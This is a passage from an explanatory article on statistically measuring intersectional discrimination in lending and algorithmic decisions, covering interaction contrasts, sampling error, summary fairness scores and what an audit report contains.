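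A crossover interaction, in which a gap changes direction, appears on every scale. In one breast cancer trial, patients under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor did better on the treatment without the drug tamoxifen, and all other patients did better on the treatment with it. Cancellation always involves a crossover, so the choice of scale matters mainly for reinforcement, where the question is whether the combined disparity is larger than the sum of its parts.

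### A test of existing fairness scores

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether scores designed for combined attributes can detect interactions. They define four kinds of discrimination using the gap by sex, the gap by race and the interaction contrast. In single-axis discrimination, only one gap is non-zero. In multiple discrimination, both gaps are non-zero and the contrast is zero. In intersectional discrimination, the contrast is non-zero and both gaps are zero. In compounded discrimination, all three are non-zero.

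They then generated five datasets of 10,000 loan applicants. Each applicant had an even chance of being a woman and, independently, an even chance of being Black. The decision depended on education, income, savings and the size and length of the loan, and on a bias with three coefficients. The last column below shows their sum for Black women.

| Dataset | Sex | Race | Both together | Total for Black women |
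| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera calculated four scores from the decisions. Demographic disparity is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest. "Slift" is based on the ratio between any two subgroups' rates, and "elift" on the ratio between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate. Subgroup unfairness is the weighted gap defined by Kearns and colleagues. All four scores were close to zero for the dataset without bias. They were higher for multiple bias than for intersectional bias, and highest for compounded bias. Kanubala and Valera conclude that the scores respond more strongly to additive bias than to interactions, and so may underestimate the discrimination that intersectionality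 theory describes.

In two further tests, they gradually increased the additive bias in one dataset and the interaction in another, and every score rose steadily in both. They also trained a logistic regression on each of the five datasets and calculated eight scores from its predictions, including gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The classifiers were about 94% accurate, and most scores were again highest when the data contained additive bias.

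However, the "intersectional" dataset does not meet the paper's own definition. The combined coefficient applies only to applicants who are both Black and women, so it shifts one subgroup out of four. If it changes their approval rate by 20 points, it changes the averages for all women and for all Black applicants by 10 points each, so neither gap is zero. Under the paper's definitions, this would be compounded discrimination, as with the lender that penalises only Black women. To produce a contrast without any gap by sex or race, the bias would have to help some subgroups and hurt others, as with approval rates of 50% for white men and Black women and 60% for Black men and white women. Coding the two attributes as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 before multiplying them would have had roughly this effect.

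The definition may be more at fault than the data. One of the paper's examples of intersectional discrimination is Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, a case about age and sexual orientation. The college's pension scheme covered a surviving partner only if the couple had married or registered their partnership before the employee turned 60, and Irish law had not allowed gay employees of Parris's age to do so in time. Older straight employees and younger gay ones did not face this obstacle. But a rule that harms only older gay employees still lowers the average for gay employees and for older employees, so it also fails the definition. A more workable definition would require the sex gap to be zero among white people and the race gap to be zero among men, with no condition on the averages.

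The "multiple" dataset has a similar weakness. Its coefficients add up within a rule that approves applicants whose score passes a threshold. Equal shifts in a threshold need not change approval rates equally, so a combined coefficient of zero does not guarantee a contrast of zero. Subgroup rates for the generated data would have settled both questions, but the paper does not give them.

The way the scores are scaled also limits what the comparison can show. For each score, Kanubala and Valera subtracted the lowest value among the five datasets and divided by the range:

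scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Scaling gives the dataset with the lowest score a 0 and the one with the highest a 1, whether the original scores ran from 0 to 0.6 or from 0.02 to 0.06. A scaled value near zero for the dataset without bias is therefore not evidence that a score is well calibrated. The paper describes some above-zero scores for the trained classifiers on that dataset as possible false positives, but after scaling, a value above zero means only that another dataset scored lower.

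Scaling preserves the order of the datasets on each score, so it did not cause the higher result for multiple bias. That result is puzzling because the total bias against Black women is smaller in that dataset than in the intersectional one (1.75 versus 2.00). Some of the bias may have entered through education and income, which can also depend on sex and race in the simulation, or the threshold may have magnified it. With only one random draw per dataset, it is hard to tell. Two of the four scores, slift and demographic disparity, are also not independent evidence, because both depend only on the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest as the paper defines them.

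The claim that existing scores favour additive bias is therefore weakly supported. The more modest claim, that they cannot distinguish additive bias from an interaction, is correct and can be shown without a simulation. Demographic disparity is 0.31 for the additive lender, 0.33 for the penalty lender and 0.29 for the advantage lender.

### More attributes and more subgroups

Many audits test for an interaction more simply, by reporting any subgroup that fares worse than the group defined by each of its attributes alone. This test fails for the additive lender, which approves 50% of women, 50% of Black applicants and 45% of Black women. An auditor would report Black women as an intersectional case even though the contrast is zero.

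Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, ran the usual test on 150 synthetic datasets in which attributes had separate effects but no interactions. Each dataset had 738 subgroups defined by two attribute values, and the test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of them. Part of the problem is that auditors check for chance by shuffling identities among the people in the data, which shows what would happen if identity had no effect at all. Almost any real effect then looks significant, even when the attributes' separate effects simply add together.

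Their alternative extends the interaction contrast to many attributes. It fits a linear regression with a coefficient for every value of every attribute and no terms for combinations. A subgroup's score is the distance between its actual average and the regression's prediction. To estimate what scores chance could produce, the method keeps each person's predicted value, randomly flips the sign of the prediction error, and repeats the calculation 2,000 times. This preserves the separate effects of the attributes and removes their interactions. The method reported 0.09 false subgroups per dataset. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of a known size, it found 84% of them, while the usual measure found 32%, even with the better check for chance.

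They then asked 13 open language models to rate 10,000 invented Indian people on questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. The new method found interactions in 3.0% of subgroups, while the usual test reported them in 7.1%. Only about nine subgroups per model appeared on both lists, so the usual test was missing interactions as well as reporting false ones. In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. Their direction changed with the wording of the prompt, and a rating of someone's personality isn't a decision about them, so these results are better for deciding where to look than for measuring harm.

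The choice of scale matters here too. When the researchers rounded the synthetic answers to a four- or five-point scale, as in a real questionnaire, the new method reported at least one subgroup in 20% of datasets with no planted interaction, because rounding alone had created departures from additivity.

Public health researchers often use a different method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, or MAIHDA. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, demonstrate it on simulated data with 33,000 people in 384 subgroups, which combine sex, race, education, income and age. A regression with a term for every combination would be unwieldy at that size. MAIHDA instead treats the subgroups as a sample of places a person could be, much as an education researcher treats schools.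 The first step is the model

outcome of person i in subgroup j = overall average + u(j) + e(i,j),

where u(j) is the subgroup's departure from the average and e(i,j) is the person's departure from the subgroup. The share of variation that lies between subgroups is

variance of u / (variance of u + variance of e).

The second step adds a coefficient for each attribute value. These coefficients account for the additive effects, so the remaining variance of u is interaction. The model also pulls the estimates for small subgroups towards the additive prediction, which makes them less erratic.

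*Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers using multilevel analysis* reports that 23.2% of the variation in whether people in its data had a primary care provider lay between subgroups. Age accounted for 48.4% of that between-subgroup variation, immigration status for 17.8% and gender for 5.0%.

These percentages can be small even when a disparity is serious, because most of the variation in any set of yes-or-no decisions is between individuals. In a simple linear version of the method, worked out by hand for the three lenders, subgroups account for 2% of the variation in the additive lender's decisions and 3% for the other two, although the best- and worst-treated subgroups are 20 points apart at every lender. After the second step, none of the between-subgroup variance remains for the additive lender, and a third remains for each of the others. Variance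 has no sign, so an auditor has to look at the individual subgroup estimates to distinguish a penalty for Black women from an advantage for white men.

Even the estimates can mislead. At the lender that penalises only Black women, their rate is 5 points below the additive prediction of 45%. But white men are also 5 points below their prediction of 65%, and Black men and white women are 5 points above theirs. This happens because two attributes with two values each have only one interaction, which the model spreads over all four subgroups. An auditor who assumes that every subgroup below its prediction is mistreated would wrongly include white men. The original rates show that only Black women are treated differently.

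For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually fit MAIHDA with logistic regression, so "additive" means that effects add on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale matters for the lender that approves 80%, 40%, 40% and 20% of applicants in the four groups. If there were no interaction, its approval rate for Black women would be 0% on the difference scale, 20% on the ratio scale and 10% on the odds scale. The actual rate of 20% is therefore 20 percentage points higher than expected on the difference scale, as expected on the ratio scale and 10 points higher on the odds scale.

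Researchers disagree about how much MAIHDA improves on ordinary regression. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) describes a simulation by Lizotte and colleagues in which both methods were highly accurate with 100,000 people and 3,125 in each subgroup. Lizotte and colleagues also dispute what some of MAIHDA's terms mean, but Evans and colleagues consider this criticism unfounded, according to *Understanding unequal ageing*. In tests by Rahul and colleagues, MAIHDA found 76% of the planted interactions in rounded data, but only 28% of the subgroups it reported were correct. They ran it as other researchers had published it, with no correction for testing hundreds of subgroups at once. MAIHDA is probably better suited to describing the overall pattern of inequality than to accusing a lender of mistreating a particular subgroup.

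Game theory offers a related way to separate joint effects from individual ones. Suppose v is what a team of players can earn. The joint contribution of two players is commonly defined as v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is the interaction contrast again, with players in place of attributes. A larger team's joint contribution is whatever the contributions of the smaller teams within it do not account for. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Measuring and Explaining Metric Compatibility* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues use this kind of breakdown to turn each metric into an "interaction vector", a list of contributions from combinations of attributes. They then compare two metrics by the angle between their vectors. The metrics are compatible if the vectors point the same way and conflict if the vectors point in opposite directions.

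Across six datasets, seven models and six methods for reducing bias, the typical compatibility between fairness and usefulness was about zero, so the two were mostly unrelated rather than opposed. A few combinations of a small number of attributes caused most of the conflicts. Measuring compatibility could help a lender predict whether improving one metric will worsen another, but it does not replace the contrast, because it compares metrics rather than subgroups.

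### Reading a contrast as a cause

A contrast of −20 in a lender's records shows that the sex gap differs between Black and white applicants, but not that the lender reacts to the combination of race and sex. The lender might look only at income, and Black women who apply might have lower incomes than adding the separate race and sex gaps in income would predict.

VanderWeele and Knol separate two causal questions that researchers might use a contrast to answer. They imagine a trial in which homeless people are randomly assigned to a housing programme, and the programme keeps more people out of hospital if they have part-time work. The trial reliably shows that the programme works better for people with jobs, but not that giving someone a job would make it work better for them, because employment was not random and might only be a sign of better mental health. To conclude that two factors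 interact as causes, researchers have to rule out other explanations for the effects of both.

The experiment in which five language models scored résumés meets this condition because An, Huang and colleagues assigned both race and sex at random, whereas lending records do not meet it. In 2016, philosophers of science proposed interpreting some typical claims of intersectionality causally. Researchers would draw a diagram of how race, sex and other factors affect an outcome, then test whether the combination has an effect that the separate factors lack. The résumé experiment avoids the common objection that nobody can change a person's race to see what happens, because the researchers only had to change the information given to the model.

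With random assignment, a contrast can set a minimum on how many individual decisions depend on the combination of race and gender. Suppose an experiment produced the rates of the lender that penalises only Black women, and being Black or being a woman never helps an applicant there. Then for at least 20% of applications, the lender would approve either a Black man or a white woman but refuse a Black woman with the same file. Under the same assumption, the lender that favours white men would approve at least 20% of applications from a white man but refuse the same applications from a Black man, a white woman or a Black woman. A contrast of zero means that there are equal numbers of both kinds of application, which could be none or many.

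### Whether a contrast can capture intersectionality

Many scholars would object that none of this measures intersectionality. Crenshaw's theory concerns how racism, sexism and other systems of power shape each other, and a difference between four approval rates leaves that out. Evans and colleagues, who developed MAIHDA for this field, largely agree. They distinguish between what people at an intersection experience and the effect of that experience on an outcome. Black women may face discrimination that nobody else does, yet its effect on a particular rate may be no larger than the sum of the separate effects of race and gender. Evans and colleagues therefore argue that finding no statistical interaction is not evidence for or against intersectionality, which they see as a framework for asking questions rather than a hypothesis to test. They also warn that publishing gaps between subgroups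 without explaining what produces them can encourage readers to assume biological causes.

Auditors and courts still need to answer a narrower question, and the contrast lets them do so. Crenshaw herself wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and when the outcome is a loan or a job, an auditor can check whether the harm exceeds that sum. If General Motors had dismissed Black women at a rate that neither its treatment of Black men nor its treatment of white women could explain, that figure would have directly answered a court that wanted two separate claims. The objection does rule out using the contrast to filter which gaps need justifying. At the additive lender, Black women have a 45% chance of a loan and white men have a 65% chance, and that 20-point gap is no easier to justify because it is the sum of two smaller ones.

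A contrast of zero can also hide interactions, because it averages over everything the auditor has not separated, and contrasts can cancel just as gaps do. Suppose a lender has two branches of equal size. One approves 60% of white men, Black men and white women, and 40% of Black women. The other approves 70% of white men and 50% of everyone else. Together, the branches approve 65% of white men, 55% of Black men and white women, and 45% of Black women. These are exactly the rates of the additive lender, although race and sex interact strongly at both branches.

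## Estimating many gaps and reducing them to one score

Most of the rates in the examples so far were exact. A real auditor has a limited number of past decisions, so part of every gap is due to chance. A lender that treats everyone alike will still approve slightly different shares of each subgroup in any year. An audit that combines race, sex and age at every branch can also produce hundreds of gaps, and most readers will want one number.

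### How precise a subgroup's rate is

The standard error of a rate p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 30 people and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points and the interval is about ±18 points. Halving that width takes four times as many people.

The gap between two such subgroups is even less precise, at ±25 points, because both rates are uncertain. If a lender gives two subgroups of 30 people the same 50% chance of approval, the lower observed rate will be less than 80% of the higher one more than a third of the time, and the lender will fail the four-fifths rule by chance.

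For equalised odds, n includes only the people with the relevant outcome. In the example of the bank with 8,000 mortgage applications, a tenth of young workers repaid on time, so an audit of 300 of them would measure their true positive rate on only 30 people.

Estimating the interaction contrast takes even more data. Suppose 400 applicants are split equally between four subgroups defined by race and sex, and about half of each subgroup is approved. The gap by sex compares 200 people with 200 others and has a standard error of 5 points. The contrast combines four rates, each based on 100 people, and has a standard error of 10 points. Measuring it as precisely as the gap by sex would require four times the data, or 1,600 applicants. The lender that penalised only Black women had a contrast of −20 points, which an auditor with 400 applicants could barely distinguish from zero.

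Unequal subgroup sizes widen the interval, because the smallest subgroup contributes most of the error. With 1,000 applicants in four equal subgroups, the contrast has an interval of ±12 points. If the subgroups have 450, 450, 60 and 40 members, the interval is ±21 points.

The simple formula is also unreliable for very small subgroups. If a lender refuses all five members of a subgroup, the formula gives an approval rate of 0% with no uncertainty, while an exact 95% interval runs from 0% to 52%. Auditors should use an exact interval, or a good approximation such as Wilson's, whenever counts are small.

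### Why the largest gap is usually too large

The largest observed gap between subgroups tends to be too large, even when each observed rate is as likely to be too high as too low. The highest observed rate is probably above that subgroup's true rate, and the lowest is probably below its true rate, so subtracting one from the other adds the two errors together.

The table shows the average largest gap that chance alone produces when every subgroup has a true rate of 50%.

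| Number of subgroups | 30 people in each | 300 people in each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 19 points | 6 points |
| 14 | 31 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 45 points | 14 points |

With 30 applicants in each of New York City's 14 combinations of race and sex, the largest gap between groups would typically be about 31 percentage points even if the employer had no underlying disparity.

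The problem affects nearly every summary score in use. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the scores they could find in research papers and open-source software and showed that all of them tend to overstate disparities. For the average distance between each subgroup's rate and the mean, the reason is the absolute value. Chance pushes some rates up and others down, but taking absolute values stops these errors from offsetting each other. For the variance of the rates, the size of the bias has an exact formula:

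expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

Small subgroups have large standard errors, so they contribute most of the bias. In the Adult data, some combinations of race and sex have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one person.

An auditor also can't compare scores across different groupings, according to slides in the *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), because each grouping's score is biased by a different amount. A lender's score for race and sex combined will usually be higher than its score for sex alone, even if the lender treats everyone equally. A company that believes an inflated score may change its model to remove a disparity that doesn't exist, and make the model less accurate for everyone.

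### Correcting for chance

Based on the formula for the variance, we can correct for chance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies still use it. Suppose 14 subgroups of 30 people have rates near 50%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The observed variance is then 0.0121, of which chance accounts for about 0.0083. The remaining 0.0038 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the result is negative, the convention is to report zero.

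Putting an interval around a summary score is harder. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data, recalculates the score for each and measures how much it varies. Lum and colleagues show that this can fail badly, because the observed rates are already more spread out than the true ones and resampling adds a second layer of noise. If 14 subgroups of 30 people all had a true rate of 50%, the standard deviation between subgroups would be zero, but the bootstrap would typically put it at about 13 points. Their "double-corrected" estimator removes both layers of noise. On the Adult data, disparities were statistically significant with the uncorrected scores but not with the corrected one.

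The corrected variance measures how much subgroups differ but not which ones fare badly. To estimate a particular subgroup's rate, an auditor can use shrinkage, which moves each observed rate towards the average according to how noisy it is:

estimate = average + k × (observed rate − average),

where k = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error).

In the example, k is 0.31 for a subgroup of 30 people. If its observed approval rate is 30% and the average is 50%, the estimate is 44%. A subgroup of 300 people with the same observed rate would have an estimate of 34%. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but if a lender mistreats one small subgroup, shrinkage will make that subgroup look closer to average than it is. An auditor should therefore publish the observed rates too.

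Auditors can also pool data. Combining several years of decisions gives larger subgroups and does little harm if the lender's rules have stayed the same. Combining several subgroups is riskier because it brings back the averaging that the audit was meant to undo. If an auditor merges Black women with Black men, a penalty that applies only to Black women will look smaller than it is.

An auditor who tests many subgroups also has to allow for the number of tests. If 14 subgroups have no real disparity and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, there is about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here widens an interval of ±18 points to ±27. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups flagged, which suits an audit meant to decide where to look next.

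### Counting only what chance cannot explain

One recent measure builds sampling error into the score. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), by researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, compares each subgroup with everyone outside it and calculates a 95% interval for the gap. The "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The summary score is the average excess over all subgroups.

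For example, a 20-point gap with an interval from 17 to 23 points counts as 17. If the interval runs from 2 to 38 points, the same gap counts as 2, and if it runs from −5 to 45, it counts as 0. The score is therefore a cautious minimum rather than an estimate of how large the gaps are.

The researchers calculated the score for gaps in true positive rates on five public datasets, using neural networks trained without a fairness constraint. The average excess was 12.9 points on the COMPAS data, 9.0 on US census data about public health insurance, 2.0 on the Adult data, 0.6 on Taiwanese credit-card data and 0.1 on German credit data. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, they found significant gaps in 27 of 35 subgroups on COMPAS, 61 of 221 on Adult and an average of 0.3 of 31 on the German data.

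They also used the idea to train models, by penalising gaps mainly where the evidence for them is strong. On each dataset, this at least halved the score and lost less predictive quality than the six other methods they tried, although the margin on the German data was negligible. The comparison somewhat favours their method, which was designed to reduce the score they used to judge it. A test on artificial data is more informative. An ordinary penalty reduced the gaps in very small subgroups by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 points in new data, so much of what it removed was noise. The new method reduced these gaps by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 points in new data.

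The measure's main weakness is that it misses real disparities in small subgroups. The researchers created subgroups with a true positive rate of 70%, compared with 85% for nearly everyone else, and varied how many people in them deserved a favourable decision. The measure detected the 15-point gap 9% of the time with about 5 such people, 52% of the time with 30, and 95% of the time with 120.

A score near zero can therefore mean either that a system is fair or that the auditor has too little data. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and the researchers used half of them for testing, so its score of 0.1 points is weak evidence of fairness. A lender could also get a lower score by keeping poor records, because a smaller sample gives wider intervals. The intervals are not corrected for multiple tests, so some of the gaps that count towards the score will still be due to chance.

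When an audit detects no gap in a small subgroup, the paper recommends treating the question as unresolved. An auditor can collect more data or look at other evidence, such as the decision rules, the information they use and the organisation's documented practices. This seems right, because a rule that refuses everyone with a certain visa is visible in the code even if only four people with that visa have applied.

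### The three choices behind a score

Even with unlimited data, an auditor would have to decide how to turn many rates into one number. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) identifies three choices that determine a summary score.

The auditor first chooses whether to compare each subgroup with every other subgroup or with the average. Either comparison can use differences or ratios. With ten subgroups, there are 45 pairs to compare but only ten comparisons with the average.

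The next step is to combine the resulting gaps. The auditor can take the largest gap, add the gaps up, or add up their squares so that large gaps count for more. The auditor can also use the share of gaps above some tolerance, but this ignores how far above it they are.

Finally, the auditor can give some gaps more weight than others. Weighting by the number of people reduces noise. Giving small subgroups extra weight instead protects the people who are easiest to overlook. Monnier and colleagues also suggest weighting pairs by how many attributes they differ on, so a gap between young white men and older Black women would count more than a gap between young white men and young white women.

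These choices differ between existing scores. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference is the largest unweighted gap between any two groups. The measure by Kearns and colleagues weights the gap between each subgroup's rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's size, then takes the largest result.

The table shows how much the choices matter for four invented lenders, each with four equal subgroups.

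| Lender | Approval rates | Largest gap | Largest distance from average | Mean distance from average | Pairs over 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subgroup left out | 10%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 80 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Two blocks | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 67% |
| Gradual | 10%, 40%, 60%, 90% | 80 | 40 | 25 | 50% |
| Two extremes | 10%, 50%, 50%, 90% | 80 | 40 | 20 | 83% |

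All four lenders have the same largest gap, although one mistreats a quarter of its applicants and another half. The lender with two extremes is the fairest when measured by mean distance from the average, but the least fair when measured by the share of pairs more than 30 points apart.

Monnier and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four unequal profiles whose lowest and highest rates were 0.1 and 0.9, so all four tied on the largest gap. They then ranked the profiles by four other scores, and no two rankings were the same. In every pair of profiles, each ranked better than the other on at least one score.

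They also trained seven standard classifiers on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across ten subgroups defined by race and sex. Each classifier was the fairest by at least one score. A support vector machine ranked first when the score was the largest gap, but last on every score that counted gaps above a tolerance. A decision tree ranked poorly on scores that add up the gaps, but first on the score that counted gaps above 20 points.

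Some of this disagreement could be noise. The smallest race and sex subgroups in the Adult data have fewer than 50 people, and only those with high incomes count towards a true positive rate. A few people could therefore have changed some of the rankings, which have no margins of error. The invented profiles avoid this problem because their rates are exact.

A larger test used 1,000 randomly generated sets of rates. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.87 with four subgroups and between 0.49 and 0.79 with eight. A correlation of 0.49 means two scores disagree about roughly one pair in four. The largest change in rank was 853 places, when the score changed from the sum of the distances from the average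 to the largest distance. Real models trained for the same task probably produce less varied rates than random numbers do, so these figures are a better guide to how much scores can disagree than to how much they usually do.

Most research on combined attributes uses the largest gap by default. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) defend this choice by citing the philosopher John Rawls, whom they read as implying that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group. But the largest gap doesn't measure how the worst-off group fares. If a lender approves 90% of one subgroup and 50% of another, it can halve the gap by cutting the first rate to 70%, which helps neither subgroup. The lowest approval rate would fit the Rawlsian argument better.

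Monnier and colleagues think the choice of score should depend on which pattern is most harmful. For a tool that assesses criminal defendants, the main worry might be that one subgroup faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment, so they suggest counting only large gaps in false positive rates. For incomes, the worry might be widespread inequality, so they suggest adding up all the gaps. This is sensible, but the auditor should choose the score before seeing the results. Each of the seven models was the fairest by some score, so a company that chooses afterwards can probably find one that favours the model it wanted.

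### Measuring inequality between people

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow a score from the study of income inequality. They assign every person a benefit b from the decision and measure how unequally the benefits are spread. For demographic parity, the benefit is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. For fairness between individuals, they use

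b = decision − true outcome + 1.

A lender's correct decisions then give a benefit of 1. A good borrower whom the lender refuses gets 0, and a bad borrower whom it approves gets 2. The generalised entropy index of n people with an average benefit μ is

(1 / (nα(α − 1))) × Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1],

where α is a constant other than 0 or 1 that sets how much weight large benefits get. Speicher and colleagues use α = 2 in their experiments, which makes the index half the variance of the benefits divided by μ². It is zero if everyone gets the same benefit.

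The index has a convenient property, which is that it splits exactly into two parts. Between-group inequality is what would remain if every person received their group's average benefit. Within-group inequality is a weighted sum of the inequality among the members of each group. (This differs from a within-part gap, which compares two groups in the same branch or hospital.)

In the first version of the bank example, with 8,000 mortgage applications, the average benefit is 1.10 for experienced workers and 1.24 for young workers, and the index is 0.109. The between-group part is only 0.0014, or about 1% of the index. The bank satisfies equalised odds, so this part comes from the difference in repayment rates. Young workers have a higher average benefit because more of them got a mortgage they cannot repay, though it is debatable whether such a mortgage is a benefit.

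Between-group inequality was also a small part of the total in real data. For one model that Speicher and colleagues trained on COMPAS, the overall index reached about 0.6 at some decision thresholds, while the part between race and sex groups never exceeded about 0.01. The between-group part never shrinks when an auditor splits groups further, and if every person is a separate group, all the inequality is between groups. So even without noise, an auditor can't fairly compare the between-group figure for two sexes with the figure for 14 combinations of race and sex.

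Their main finding is that reducing between-group inequality can increase within-group inequality. Suppose that, among the models that meet some accuracy requirement, one has the lowest overall inequality and another has the lowest between-group inequality. The second model has less between-group inequality than the first but more overall inequality, so its within-group inequality must be higher by more than the reduction between groups.

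They tested this on COMPAS with a method that equalises false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the constraint, between-group inequality fell and inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Overall inequality also rose over part of the range. A company that reports only the gap between groups would call this an improvement. It might still be one, since the law and many people's moral views give special weight to differences by race, while the index treats every inequality alike.

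The index also depends on how the auditor defines the benefit. Speicher and colleagues give an example in which 70% of the people who should get an unfavourable decision belong to group A and 30% to group B. One classifier has false positive rates of 80% for A and 60% for B, and another has 60% for A and 80% for B, so both have a 20-point gap. If a correct decision counts as the benefit, the between-group index is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second, so the first looks worse. But a loan applicant might count a mistaken approval as the benefit. The index is then 0.008 for the first classifier and 0.010 for the second, so the second looks worse.

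### Mutual information as a score

Mutual information, which Hamman and Dutta used to measure local and global disparity, can also summarise disparity across any number of subgroups in one score. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) propose a general version that also works for decisions with more than two possible outcomes, such as credit grades. For equalised odds, an auditor can choose how much weight to give disparity among good borrowers and among bad ones.

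According to the paper, raw values from different fairness criteria are not directly comparable. This is partly because the maximum score depends on how predictable the decisions are. The score for demographic parity can reach 1 bit if a lender approves half its applicants, but no more than 0.47 bits if it approves 10%. Dividing the score by the entropy of the decision puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

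Mutual information has the same upward bias as other scores. With 14 subgroups of 30 people each and no real disparity, chance would produce about 0.022 bits on average. That is more than half the 0.036 bits of disparity that Hamman and Dutta measured between men and women in the Adult data, so an uncorrected score from a small audit could easily be mistaken for a real disparity.

### How an average brings cancellation back

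A summary score can also hide gaps that cancel, the same problem that led the auditor to look at subgroups. The lender with two branches had a gap of +40 points at one and −40 at the other. The signed gaps average zero, although their absolute values average 40 points.

The same thing can happen with individuals. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, score each person by the difference between the model's prediction for them and the average prediction for similar people. They point out that differences from individual neighbours can partly cancel in this average. Three invented applicants show how:

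| Applicant's prediction | Predictions for four similar people | Difference from their average | Average absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 0 | 40 points |
| 50% | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | −40 points | 40 points |

The first two applicants get the same score, although the model treats the second very differently from all comparable applicants. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the average absolute difference between pairs of similar people, in which opposite differences can't cancel. In their experiments, training a model to reduce the first measure generally reduced the second too, so cancellation did not seem to undermine their method on those datasets.

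Averaging absolute gaps keeps real gaps from cancelling, as they can in a signed average, but it also keeps chance errors from cancelling. With 14 subgroups of 30 people each and no real disparity, the mean absolute distance from the average would be about 7 points. An auditor who uses absolute values should therefore also correct for chance errors.

### Whether to report a single score

The best argument for a single score is that some decisions require one. Lum and colleagues describe developers who have to choose among hundreds or thousands of versions of a model, too many for anyone to compare using tables of subgroup rates. Software that trains a model to be fairer also needs a number to minimise. Monnier and colleagues add that many organisations already find fairness tools hard to adopt, and that few practitioners would examine every subgroup in detail. If auditors don't choose a score,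 they will probably use whichever one their software calculates by default.

The argument against a single score is that it omits the details needed to act on it, such as which subgroup does worst and at which branch. Lenders that need different remedies can also get the same score, as the three lenders with different interaction contrasts did.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible bias, and for many of these systems the duty applies from December 2027. Grazioso and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how to measure bias. The test in EU discrimination law is whether a practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An unsigned score can't show this, because it doesn't identify which group is disadvantaged.

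A reasonable compromise is to shortlist models by score, then examine the full table of subgroup rates for each before choosing one. A developer can use a noise-corrected score to reduce 1,000 models to five, for example. An auditor assessing a single system has much less need for a score, because fourteen rates with their intervals fit on half a page.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose a lender has decided 900 applications, and the auditor chose in advance to compare each subgroup with white men. The core of the report might look like this:

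| Subgroup | Applicants | Approved | Rate (95% interval) | Gap from white men (95% interval) | Smallest gap likely to be detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 400 | 240 | 60% (55 to 65) | – | – |
| White women | 350 | 210 | 60% (55 to 65) | 0 (−7 to +7) | 10 points |
| Black men | 120 | 66 | 55% (46 to 64) | −5 (−15 to +5) | 14 points |
| Black women | 30 | 12 | 40% (25 to 58) | −20 (−38 to −2) | 26 points |

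The last column gives the true gap that an audit of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting. For Black women, that gap is larger than the one the auditor observed. The interval for their observed gap just excludes zero, but correcting for three comparisons widens it to between −42 and +2 points. The interaction contrast is −15 points, with an interval from −36 to +6, so the auditor can't tell from these data whether Black women face a separate penalty.

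The report should describe the gap for Black women as large and unresolved. The auditor could read the files of the 18 Black women the lender refused, check which rules affected them, and add decisions from earlier years to the data. The result for white women is much more certain, since a gap of more than 7 points in either direction is unlikely.

The report should also include the same table for true positive rates and for false positive rates, with the number of good or bad borrowers in place of the number of applicants. If the lender has several branches, the report should give the signed gaps and counts for each one. It should also give the number of applicants with no recorded race or sex, the subgroups the auditor merged or left out, and the number of comparisons the auditor made, including those that found nothing. If the report includes a summary score, it should explain what the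 score compares, how it combines and weights the gaps, and what value would be expected by chance alone. For example, if four subgroups of these sizes all had the same 60% chance of approval, the largest gap would still average about 10.5 points.

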